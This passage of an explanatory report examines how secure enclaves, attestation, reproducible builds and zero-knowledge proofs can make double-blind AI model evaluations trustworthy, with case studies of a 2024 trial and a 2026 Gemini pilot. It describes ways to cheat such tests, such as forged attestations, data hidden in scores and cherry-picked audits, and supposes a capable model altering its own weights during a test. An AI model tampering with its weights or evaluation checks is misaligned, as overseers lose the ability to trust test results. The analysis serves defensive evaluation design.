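An operator could show the evaluator a genuine report from one machine and collect the questions on another. To prevent this, the enclave generates a new key pair when it starts and puts a hash of the public key into the report. The evaluator encrypts the questions with that public key, and only the enclave that produced the report can decrypt them.

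The operator could also save a report from before it changed the software and present it again afterward. To prevent this, the evaluator sends a new random number, called a nonce, that the enclave must include in its report. A report saved earlier won't contain that number, so the evaluator can tell that it is old.

Neither party releases a secret until these checks pass. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the owner's weights are stored encrypted and a separate key server holds the decryption key. The server checks the enclave's attestation, encrypts that key with the enclave's new public key and sends it to the enclave. The evaluator can protect the questions in the same way. If a hash differs from the expected value, both parties keep their secrets and the test does not start.

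Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protected area has to include those too. Nvidia's recent GPUs have built-in identity keys. The verifier sends the GPU a random number, gets back a signed report that includes it, and compares the hashes in the report with reference values that Nvidia publishes. The main processor and the GPU encrypt everything they send each other. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that attesting an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU together took about 1.2 seconds. That figure excludes network delays and one signature check, which was skipped because the machine was a pre-production model, but even a minute would add little to a test that takes hours.

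### Why a hash needs a reproducible build

A hash identifies a program without revealing what the program does. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that if the program is secret, an outsider can confirm only that "something with this digest is running". The outsider could not tell from the hash whether the program copies every question to the owner.

Publishing the source code only partly solves this problem. The chip runs a version compiled into machine instructions, and whoever compiles it could add something that isn't in the source the evaluator read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the assurance fails as soon as one of the parties controls the build.

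Their preferred remedy is a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Each party compiles the program itself and compares the hash of its copy with the hash in the attestation. Ordinary software often fails this check for mundane reasons, such as the compiler writing the time into the file or fetching a newer version of a library.

An evaluator without engineers can rely on someone else's rebuild. According to Trask and colleagues, a single rebuilder who gets a different hash and publishes it is enough to expose a substituted program. That should help campaign groups in particular, since they don't have to know in advance who the rebuilder will be, as long as someone honest and competent actually does the rebuild.

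If a build can't be made reproducible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the compiled file with the source, or use a ready-made program that a third party has vouched for. Imamura builds on another option, which Hugenroth and colleagues proposed in 2025. The source code is compiled inside an enclave, and the chip signs a statement giving the hash of the source and the hash of the file it produced. This works even if the source is secret, as long as outsiders can inspect the compiling program.

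None of these methods covers the chip's firmware, which AMD and Intel keep closed. The firmware therefore remains part of the trusted base, meaning everything and everyone the guarantee depends on. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because the parties already trust the manufacturer to certify its chips, and because every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud company can't prepare a special version for one victim. That is a good reason not to worry about the cloud company, but it is less reassuring to a government that suspects a rival state of having influence over the manufacturer.

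A match between the hash and the source proves only which program started. Asad and colleagues stress that attestation does not show that the program is free of bugs, or that nobody has broken into it since.

### Two users who do not trust each other

The mechanism described so far protects one customer from the cloud company. A model test puts two customers into the same enclave, which does not automatically protect them from each other. Suppose the model's owner writes the test program and has it send the questions to the owner's office. The hardware would still hide the questions from the cloud company on the way, and the attestation would still be genuine.

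If the program contains no secrets, this is easy to fix, because both parties can approve it in advance. Trask and colleagues return to Yao's two millionaires. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that accepts two bank balances, announces who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down. Both millionaires read the program, check its hash and send in their balances. They get the same answer as they would from Yao's procedure, without its scrambled numbers, but they now depend on a chip manufacturer.

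A model test is harder because the code may be secret as well. The owner's inference code, which uses the weights to produce answers, reveals the model's design. The evaluator's scoring code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Neither party can sensibly approve code it isn't allowed to read.

Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking the secret code into small pieces. A model's inference code consists mostly of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Public libraries like PyTorch supply these operations, so only their arrangement is secret. The parties first agree on a list of functions that cannot send data out of the enclave. The owner then submits its code with the secret passages blacked out, and software in the enclave checks that those passages call only functions on the list. The evaluator reads the visible code and the result of the check, then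 decides whether to approve. The owner reviews the evaluator's code in the same way, and nothing runs until both have approved.

OpenMined, a nonprofit whose staff worked on the scheme, provides software for these steps. The software also lets each side upload a dummy model or dummy questions so the other side can get its code working before the real test. The party that rents the machine can turn it off but has no other special power.

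The list restricts where data can go, but it can't prove that the hidden code does the right calculation. Code that uses only additions and multiplications could still include a second, more cautious model that handles only the dangerous questions. An evaluator who can't read the inference code would need another way to rule that out.

The result can also leak information, because it has to leave the enclave. A dishonest evaluator could write scoring code that hides information about the weights in the decimal places of the score. The parties can limit this by agreeing on the format of the result beforehand. A count of correct answers out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it can carry at most about 9 bits of information, while the weights of even a small model take up billions of bits. A full record of the model's answers could carry far more hidden information than a count.

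Rewriting a commercial model to use only listed functions also takes a lot of work. In the 2026 test of one of Google's Gemini models, that was too much work, so the evaluator accepted some code that nobody outside Google had inspected.

Imamura proposes having a public auditing program read the secret code instead. The program runs inside an enclave and produces a signed verdict, which the other party can match to the code running in the test. Such an audit could reveal more than a list of function calls, such as whether confidential inputs might reach an output that others can see. Imamura's prototype only runs an existing security scanner on Python scripts.

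A verdict's reliability also depends on the tool that produced it. If a tool feeds a program random inputs and none causes a failure, other inputs still might. The owner could also run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises the other party to specify in advance which audits it requires.

### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) combined these techniques into a complete procedure that also lets later users of a model confirm that it is the one that was tested. An auditor, who may have agreed on the test with a regulator, supplies the test code and questions. The procedure has three steps, each run in a newly started enclave.

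The prepare step is optional and exists because many enclaves are too small for a full model. The owner checks the enclave's attestation and sends in the encrypted model. The enclave decrypts the model and quantises it, rounding the weights to fewer digits so they take up less memory. It then encrypts the smaller model and returns it to the owner.

In the audit step, the owner uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test code and questions, each after checking the attestation. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, which keeps malicious code in either upload from interfering with the rest of the enclave. The enclave outputs a single overall score and then shuts down.

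In the inference step, when the model is in use, the enclave fetches the earlier attestations, loads the model and hashes it. If the hash doesn't match, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise the user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer with a new attestation. A user who receives a harmful answer from a model that passed its audit could take that attestation to a regulator.

| Step | What the attestation ties together |
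|---|---|
| Prepare | Hash of the full model and hash of the quantised model |
| Audit | Hash of the tested model, hash of the test code and questions, and the score |
| Inference | Hash of the model in use, the user's prompt, the answer and the audit score |

The signature has to cover the score as well as the hashes, because otherwise anyone could attach a better score to a genuine attestation. The paper's text includes the score in the signature, but its pseudocode for the audit step signs only the hashes, which looks like a mistake.

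The attestation from the prepare step proves that the audited model was derived from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. If the owner deploys the full model, the audit score comes from a slightly different model than the one in use.

The attestations go into a public log, along with the enclave's software and the scripts for building it. Anyone can use these to rebuild the test environment and compare hashes. The log also shows whether two models were given the same questions, without revealing any of them. However, whoever runs the host machine can block the enclave's messages, and so can keep an unwelcome score out of the log. Schnabl and colleagues exclude such attacks from their analysis.

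### What the prototype achieved

Schnabl and colleagues tried the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, a freely available model with 8 billion parameters, with its weights rounded to 4 bits each. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, news articles to summarise from XSum, and user messages from ToxicChat, some of which try to provoke offensive replies. The enclave ran in Amazon's cloud on four cores of an ordinary processor, without a GPU.

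For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model outside an enclave, on a four-core machine and on an eight-core machine that cost as much to rent as the enclave. They also ran the model at 16 bits on a GPU. Speeds and prices are in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

| | Enclave | Four cores, no enclave | Eight cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
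| Correct on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (1 is best) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The results show no sign that the enclave changed the model's answers. With 500 questions and a score near 50 percent, chance alone can move the result by about 4 points either way, enough to explain the differences between the three 4-bit runs. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the GPU's higher score to more precise weights and a different limit on text length.

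The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that is for the four-core machine outside an enclave, which cost $2.61 against the GPU's $0.12. 100,000 tokens take 15 hours in the enclave and about 8 minutes on the GPU.

Most of this gap comes from using ordinary processors. The enclave adds only a factor of 2.2, mainly because it meant renting a machine twice the size. It ran just 10 percent slower than the same number of cores outside the enclave.

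Another weakness of the prototype is that people must trust Amazon, which both designs the enclave technology and runs the cloud, and so could compromise a test without colluding with another company. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several companies' enclaves, so that a reader who trusts any one of those companies can rely on the score. But each extra enclave is another place from which the model and the questions could leak.

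### What enclaves cost on current GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with enclave support to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of 5, and thought the technology could not span several GPUs. In measurements from 2026, the overhead was much lower and the technology worked across several GPUs.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compares the speed of two open models on a single Nvidia H100 with and without an enclave. The enclave reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 15 percent for the model with 7 billion parameters and by 17.5 percent for the one with 30 billion. (The paper reports losses of 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides by the slower speed.) If 100,000 tokens cost 12 cents without an enclave, a 15 percent loss of speed raises the cost to about 14 cents.

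Schambach and colleagues found a larger slowdown on an H200 with an 8-billion-parameter model. The time between tokens grew by 35 to 74 percent, and the increase tended to be smaller when the GPU handled many requests at once.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. With the protection on, the GPU calculates as fast as without it, but each command from the main processor takes about 12 microseconds longer because the two encrypt the channel between them. In a test program that sent 181 separate commands per step, the protection made a step take 2.41 times as long. When the researchers bundled the commands into one, the protection made a step take only 1.04 times as long.

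Software therefore matters more than hardware for speed on a single GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured a 34 to 39 percent loss of speed with a standard version of a popular program for running models. The loss was under 1 percent in their main comparison using a modified version that doesn't wait for each encrypted transfer, although they ran that comparison on a different, larger model.

With several GPUs, the links between them need encryption too. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters on Nvidia's B200s and, for answers of about 2,000 tokens, lost about 1.5 percent of its speed on four GPUs and 3 percent on eight. For answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was about 14 percent, because the GPUs exchange the most data while the model reads the prompt, and that stage takes up more of the total time when the answer is short. A multiple-choice benchmark would therefore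 slow down proportionally more than a long task for an AI agent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which makes attestation software, so they have an interest in reporting small losses, but they published the unfavourable figures as well.

The largest models may not fit on one machine. Eight B200s have about 1.46 trillion bytes of usable memory, enough to hold the weights of a model with roughly 1.4 trillion parameters at one byte each, with almost no memory left for running it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the largest models had up to a few trillion parameters. Rounding the weights to half a byte each would help, but the evaluator would then be testing a rounded version of the model.

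Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of spreading a protected model over several machines. They expect this to be harder, because the enclave mode blocks the direct route between GPUs in different machines and forces the data through the main processors. For models that fit on one machine, overhead is no longer a good reason to refuse this kind of test.

### Which of the five conditions an enclave supports

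An enclave directly supports two of the five conditions, faithful run and secrecy. The attestation connects one set of questions and one version of the test code to one score, and neither party sees what the other put in. Both guarantees require sound hardware and a program that the parties could check. Secrecy also requires a result too small to carry secret data out of the enclave.

The enclave test only partly establishes identity, because the hash shows which weights were tested but not whether the company sells the same ones. The inference step of Attestable Audits would link the tested weights to the product if companies ran their products that way. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, examined four vendors and found that none of them offers Nvidia's enclave mode through the interface its customers use.

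An enclave does nothing to make a test valid. The faulty scoring program that marked many of the MATH benchmark's own solutions wrong would have run normally in an enclave, and the chip would have signed the wrong scores.

An enclave does not make an evaluation independent of the model's owner. The owner can test 27 variants of a model, collect a genuine attestation for each and publish only the best one, unless the parties agree beforehand that every run goes into the public log and someone checks that it does.

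## The double-blind tests of 2024 and 2026, and whom the parties still had to trust

In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator never sees the model and the model's owner never sees the questions. Two organisations rehearsed one in 2024 with a public model and public data. In 2026 Google let outside evaluators test one of its commercial models this way. Both tests ran in secure enclaves, but the parties still had to trust several companies, including Google itself in the 2026 test.

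### A rehearsal with public data

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the 2024 trial, which OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published in 2019, as a stand-in for its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, as a stand-in for a confidential test. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, the first GPU with enclave support.

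Each organisation set up a server that held its real file and a mock file in the same format. A researcher wrote the test using the mock files and submitted it with rules about what could go into the enclave, how the program would run and who would get the result. Both organisations read the code and signed it. The enclave then fetched the real model and data over encrypted channels, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

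With everyone on a call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and delivering the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Trask and colleagues concluded that the time-consuming part was getting people to agree. That is hard to dispute for a test with five rows, but a real benchmark can have thousands of questions and would take much longer to run. Internal approval at each organisation may well have taken more time than the call. Trask and colleagues had planned to measure it, but they give no figure.

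The researcher could see the model's whole architecture. This was harmless with GPT-2, but few companies would allow it with a commercial model. The 2024 report also warned that when a model runs on many protected GPUs, the timing of the messages between them might reveal something about the model's design.

In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential, for example for national security. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the findings will inform voluntary standards, so the agreement does not oblige any company to submit a model.

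### The Gemini pilot

Google announced its pilot on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it as a way to avoid the old choice between handing over the questions and handing over the weights. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google and its partners call "frontier class" although it was cheap and more than a year old. But its weights were a commercial secret, unlike GPT-2's.

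The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model first, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

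MLCommons keeps some AILuminate prompts in reserve, and no model had processed them before the pilot. The ones AVERI used covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons had obtained them from data providers under strict non-disclosure terms and did not share them widely, even with the working groups that had defined the hazards. So even before the prompts reached the enclave, their secrecy depended on contracts.

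AVERI's pilot ran on a virtual machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and a single H100. The software included Google's programs for running Gemini, Nvidia's attestation tools, and OpenMined's PySyft, which handles the approvals. The 2026 paper by Trask and colleagues doesn't say which party started the enclave. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises Carly Tryens's report on the pilot for AVERI, calls it "Google's enclave".

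AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and OpenMined says Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

The enclave protected AVERI's test only until the model had answered. In the paper's general scheme, the answers are also scored inside the enclave and only overall scores come out, but in the pilot AVERI graded them outside, where no chip could verify the grading. Google can't dispute a grade because it hasn't seen the answer, so anyone who relies on the result has to trust that AVERI applied the criteria correctly. AVERI's representatives had also sat on the working groups that wrote those criteria. A second organisation could check a sample of the grades, but it would have to see some of the secret prompts.

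Google's announcement refers readers to the paper for the pilot's "methodology and findings", but the paper reports no scores. Readers therefore can't tell how safely Gemini behaved, or whether it did worse on the reserved prompts than on AILuminate prompts that models had already seen. A much lower score on the reserved prompts would have been evidence of contamination, the problem the pilot was meant to solve. The paper also gives the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another, so it is unclear which criteria AVERI applied.

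The paper also gives no measurement of how much the enclave slowed the model down. Its figure of less than 5 percent comes from a 2023 post on Nvidia's blog. Wang, Waqas and Smith measured losses at least three times as large on the same combination of an H100 and Intel's enclave technology. Even a loss of that size would hardly matter for a test like this one, and Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle.

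### What AVERI had to take on Google's word

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of their design. Gemini's code depended on functions that only Google has, and replacing them with public ones from an agreed list would have taken too much engineering. AVERI went ahead knowing that it could not inspect all the code that would handle its prompts.

The design also requires reproducible builds. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the expected hashes, and the build process has been externally validated. However, each build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody without the keys can produce an identical file.

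In the design, each participant independently checks the chip manufacturer's signature on the attestation. But in the pilot, the parties relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires the parties to trust Google more.

These gaps are more serious together than separately. If some of the hidden code had tried to send the prompts to Google, a properly locked-down operating system would have stopped it. But AVERI could not rebuild the operating system, and Google's services confirmed that the right one was running, so AVERI was relying on the company under test at every step.

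There is no sign that Google abused this position, but most descriptions of the pilot come from people who had reasons to present it well. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Trask, who also lists OpenMined, and OpenMined names Google among its early funders. The authors did publish the pilot's weaknesses. Isaac and colleagues were less careful in their announcement, where they wrote that Google "cannot see" the prompts, when it would be more accurate to say that Google could not have seen them by accident.

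The pilot protected the questions better than an ordinary test does, because someone at Google would have had to break the protection deliberately. In an ordinary test, an employee could let the questions into the next model's training data just by forgetting to delete a log.

Trask and colleagues also speculate about using enclaves to test very capable models on cybersecurity. They suggest that if such a model tried to change its own weights or the surrounding software, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt immediately. But the enclave hashes software only when it loads, so it would not detect a later change unless it repeated the hash during the test.

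### When the host is the party under test

An enclave's guarantees depend on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user. A hospital can reasonably assume they won't, because neither company has much to gain from reading its records.

When the cloud company also owns the model under test, the evaluator can no longer assume that the host has no motive to cheat, because a model owner would benefit from a better score and from a copy of the questions. The 2024 trial separated the roles of host and model owner better, though it had no secrets to protect.

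| Role | 2024 trial | AVERI's test in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Anthropic, with GPT-2 as a stand-in | Google |
| Evaluator | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
| Processor | AMD | Intel |
| GPU | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Attestation service | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |

The risk of collusion depends on who fills each role, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a host with no stake in the test would be willing to cheat, and a 5 percent chance that the chip manufacturer would help. If these are independent, the chance of successful collusion is 0.25 percent. If the host is instead the model's owner, with a 20 percent chance of being willing to cheat, the chance of collusion rises to 1 percent. If the owner also controls the attestation service, and the evaluator checks nothing else, the owner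 may not need the manufacturer's help, in which case the chance of successful cheating is the full 20 percent.

Even the first of those figures may be too low, because the two chances are not fully independent. The big cloud companies are among the chip manufacturers' most important customers, so a manufacturer might find it hard to refuse one. Google also designs its own AI chips. If it used those for a test, a single company would be model owner, host and chip manufacturer. The pilot avoided this by using Intel and Nvidia hardware.

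Google could restore the separation by running the next test in a competitor's cloud, but it would then have to put Gemini's weights on the competitor's computers, with only an enclave to protect them. Google might trust enclaves with AVERI's prompts but not with its own weights, because the weights are worth far more than a few thousand prompts. That would be a fair reason for caution, but it would also suggest that enclaves are not yet strong enough for the most valuable secrets.

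### What physical access changes

Model owners have a technical reason to be cautious too. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers forged attestations using inexpensive equipment. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice about research at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, confirms that physical attacks developed against older Intel processors now extend to newer ones. It also says that Intel still considers such attacks out of scope, meaning its enclaves are not designed to withstand them.

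This may be tolerable for an ordinary cloud customer, because a stranger would have to get into a guarded data centre. But the host owns the data centre, so a dishonest host is in the best position to carry out the attacks that Intel excludes, and it would not need the manufacturer's cooperation.

The 2024 report said that nobody had to trust the cloud company, and that either party could therefore host the enclave. That is true only if the host's attacks are limited to software. A host prepared to open up the machine could forge an attestation for a test that never took place, or use a forged one to persuade the other party to send its secrets to an unprotected computer.

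For tests between companies, the remaining risk is probably acceptable in most cases. A company that forged an attestation would need several employees to keep quiet, and it would face lawsuits and lose customers if anyone talked. Google would also endanger its business of renting enclaves. In return, the forger would get a better score on one benchmark or a copy of some prompts. A company would have more reason to cheat if a law kept its model off the market until it passed a certain test, because a pass could then be worth billions of dollars.

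Companies have more reason to worry about leaked weights than evaluators have to worry about leaked prompts, because an evaluator can replace the prompts, at some expense, but a company can't recall stolen weights. So each side has a reason to want the machine in its own building, much as the host and the inspector of a warhead each want control of the measuring device.

States are in a harder position. A government can order a company on its territory to open a data centre, forbid the staff to talk about it and have its best laboratories work on the chips, all without fearing a lawsuit. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so Chinese officials would have to assume that the US government could secretly demand their help. American officials would worry about a server in a Chinese data centre, where the host could have months of unsupervised access to the machine.

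Singapore's institute, a government body, relied on an American company's cloud and American chips, but it was testing for harmful content, which is very different from checking whether a rival is violating a treaty. For rivals, an enclave can be only one layer of protection. It is still worth having because a cheat who can't get in through software has to tamper with the hardware, which guards might catch.

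### Guards, locations and signatures

The parties could try to prevent physical attacks by keeping the host away from the machine. They could use a neutral building, but its operators would have physical access to both sides' secrets. The parties could instead put the server in the owner's building, with seals, cameras and guards from both sides, so that either party would have to get past the other's guards to tamper with it.

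The server must be guarded before the day of the test, because anyone who has already copied a chip's secret keys can make signatures that look genuine. Letting the evaluator choose one of several servers at random helps only if examining the others would reveal the copying, which might leave no trace. The parties would be safer buying the server from ordinary stock that neither has controlled and guarding it from then on. After the test, they would have to keep guarding it or destroy it.

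Guards also protect only the server they stand next to. An attestation shows that a genuine chip ran the program, but not where the chip was. A host could run the test on a different server from the one the guards are watching. To prevent this, the parties can record each server's public key when it enters the guarded room and accept only attestations that match a recorded key. But this fails if someone has copied the corresponding private key.

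An evaluator can also test a machine's location by timing its answers. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster, so a machine that answers a random challenge within one millisecond can be at most 150 kilometres away. Ordinary attestation is much too slow for this. Schambach and colleagues measured about 1.2 seconds, enough time for light to travel 180,000 kilometres and back, so the chip would need a special, very fast way to respond. Even then, many data centres could be within 150 kilometres, and someone with a copied key could answer from any of them. For a single test, running a short cable from the evaluator's own device to the server and watching the cable would be more convincing.

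Signatures from several organisations would solve a different problem, Google's role in checking its own test. According to the 2024 report, anyone can run an attestation service. A university, a rival cloud company and AVERI could each check the chip manufacturer's signature and compile the software, and readers could require all three to agree. Google would have to give them the manufacturer's original signature. It would also have to change how it builds the operating system, perhaps by adding its own signature as a separate final step, so that others could reproduce the earlier steps.

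However, all these organisations would be checking the same evidence. If someone has stolen a chip's key, they will all find the forged signature valid and approve it in good faith. Extra signatures from these organisations make it harder for the attestation service to issue a false attestation, but they do not protect against a compromised chip.

MLCommons could also check for a leak after a test. Before the test, it could randomly split its reserved prompts in half and use only one half. If a later Gemini model did clearly better on the used half than on the unused half, the used prompts had probably leaked. The later test would also have to be double-blind, or it would expose both halves.

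### Running the test on two manufacturers' chips

To avoid depending on a single chip manufacturer, the parties can run the test on two manufacturers' chips, much as Schnabl and colleagues suggested for their audits, and accept the score only if both runs agree. Using a second manufacturer makes a false result less likely, but it also increases the chance of a leak.

Using two manufacturers instead of one makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each manufacturer's protection has a 5 percent chance of failing, independently of the other's, and that a failure lets a cheat both fake the score and copy the secrets. With one manufacturer, the chance of each is 5 percent. With two, a cheat can fake the score only if both protections fail, a chance of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. But the secrets leak if either fails, a chance of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent.

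| Manufacturers | Chance of a false result | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Adding the second manufacturer makes a false result 4.75 percentage points less likely and a leak 4.75 points more likely. The two changes are always equal, because both are p − p², where p is the chance of failure. A second manufacturer is therefore worth adding if and only if a false result would do more harm than a leak. A third is worth adding only if a false result would be at least 19 times as harmful as a leak, because it lowers the chance of a false result by just another 0.24 points and raises the chance of a leak by another 4.5.

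A second manufacturer makes sense when a leak would do little harm, because the weights are already public and the evaluator plans to publish the questions soon. But a leak could easily be worse than a wrong score if a hostile government would like to steal the model.

The two runs may not be independent. The 2024 trial used an AMD processor and the 2026 pilot an Intel one, but both used an Nvidia GPU. Suppose the parties ran a test on one machine of each kind, each manufacturer had a 5 percent chance of failing, and one bad chip was enough to compromise a machine. Both machines could then give the same false score if Nvidia failed or if Intel and AMD both did. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9975, or about 5.2 percent. The chance of a leak, which takes only one compromised machine, is 14.3 percent. With a single machine, both chances would be 9.75 percent. The second machine makes a false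 score less likely, but the result still depends heavily on Nvidia.

If the second machine also had a GPU from another manufacturer, the chance of a false result would fall to just under 1 percent, and the chance of a leak would rise to 18.5 percent. This again assumes that the failures are independent. A host that can open one machine can probably open the other, so the two machines should also have different hosts.

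An evaluator can run half of its questions on each of the two machines, so that a failure of one exposes only half of them. This doesn't help the owner, because both machines need the full weights. Splitting the questions also makes the comparison between the machines less precise, because each machine answers different ones. With 500 questions in each half and a true score of around 50 percent, the two scores will differ by up to about 6 points in 95 percent of tests without cheating. A cheat who controlled one machine could therefore raise its score by several points, and the overall score by half as much, without attracting attention.

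## Checking a result by mathematical proof or by running it again

Using chips from two manufacturers makes the parties less dependent on either one, but they still have to trust someone's hardware. A mathematical proof could let the evaluator confirm that the model was run faithfully without trusting the chip manufacturer, because the evaluator can check the proof on any computer it chooses. If the owner ran the model on a rigged chip that gave a wrong answer, the owner could not produce a valid proof that the answer came from the model.

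### Proving that a committed model gave the answers

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated this kind of test from end to end in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The model's owner first publishes a hash of the weights as a commitment, which hides the weights from outsiders but prevents the owner from changing them later. The owner then runs the model on the test inputs and records the answers. Finally, the owner translates the model's calculation into a long list of equations and uses them to prove that some set of weights both has the published hash and produces those answers from those inputs.

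Anyone who checks the proofs learns that a single committed model gave all the answers. They also learn the model's general architecture, but not its weights or intermediate values. They see every answer unless the owner also proves that the scoring was done correctly and reveals only the score. The proofs don't show how the owner trained the model or whether customers get the same one.

Many of the newer systems use a method called sumcheck to check billions of multiplications with a short proof. Suppose the owner claims that the four values of h(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy, where x and y are each 0 or 1, add up to 11. The evaluator could add them itself, but with billions of values that would take too long. Instead, the owner adds h(x, 0) and h(x, 1), keeping x as a variable, and sends the result, 2 + 7x. The evaluator tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 2 and 9, which add up to 11. It then picks a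 random x, say 5, for which the owner's formula gives 37.

Now the owner has to show that h(5, 0) + h(5, 1) = 37. It sends the formula 11 + 15y, which gives 11 at y = 0 and 26 at y = 1, and these add up to 37. The evaluator picks a random y, say 4, for which the formula gives 71. It then calculates h(5, 4) itself and also gets 71.

If the true total were not 11, the owner would have had to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random x almost always exposes the false one. In real systems, the random numbers come from a range of billions or more. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The last step needs one value that depends on the weights. The commitment lets the owner reveal that value and prove it is consistent with the sealed weights.

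The two sides don't need to interact. The owner can calculate the "random" numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, and it can't steer the results to its advantage. The finished proof then convinces anyone who reads it, whereas a record of the interactive warhead checks would convince only the inspector who took part.

The evaluator has to trust little beyond some mathematical assumptions and the checking software. South and colleagues' system also needs public starting numbers from a one-off ceremony, and anyone who kept the secret used to generate them could forge proofs. Some newer systems use only hash functions and need no ceremony.

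### The owner still sees the questions

South and colleagues prove results on public inputs. They suggest that a benchmark could stay private if its keeper published only its hash, but whoever makes the proof needs both the weights and the questions. Wang (2026) states in *NanoZK* that such proofs hide the weights from the checker but do not hide the prompt from the company running the model. So a proof protects the owner's weights well but does not protect the evaluator's questions from the owner.

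The evaluator can get around this once by revealing newly written questions only after the owner has committed to its weights. The proof then shows that the committed model answered the questions, and that model can't have trained on them. But the owner could train later models on them, so the evaluator needs new questions for the next test. Arithmetic puzzles are easier to replace than a biology test that took specialists months to write.

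Proofs also cover only part of a modern test. According to Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), existing systems for language models prove only a single run of the model. If an AI agent searches the web or runs code during the test, the proof doesn't show that the results were real.

### What a proof costs

In 2024 South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to prove one inference by a toy language model with 250,000 parameters. Proving has become much faster since then.

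Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, measured zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B. Proving one inference, meaning one pass of a text through the model, took 388.3 seconds on a consumer graphics card, and checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. At the speed Solberg (2026) gives for zkLLM in *Sable*, 388 seconds would be enough to prove one pass of a text of very roughly 1,800 tokens.

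At that speed, a test of 1,000 prompts with one pass each would take about four and a half days on one card. A hundred cards would finish in about 65 minutes, because the proofs are independent. One pass is enough for a multiple-choice answer. It can also cover a long answer if the system proves the model's prediction at every position in the finished text. If the system proves only the last prediction, each token needs its own proof, and 1,000 answers of 200 tokens would take about two and a half years on one card.

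The table gives measurements for several systems. The hardware differs, so it shows roughly what is possible and doesn't rank them.

| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 s for one inference | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 148 s for 64 tokens | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 s for one inference | Yes |
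| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token | about 9 s for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

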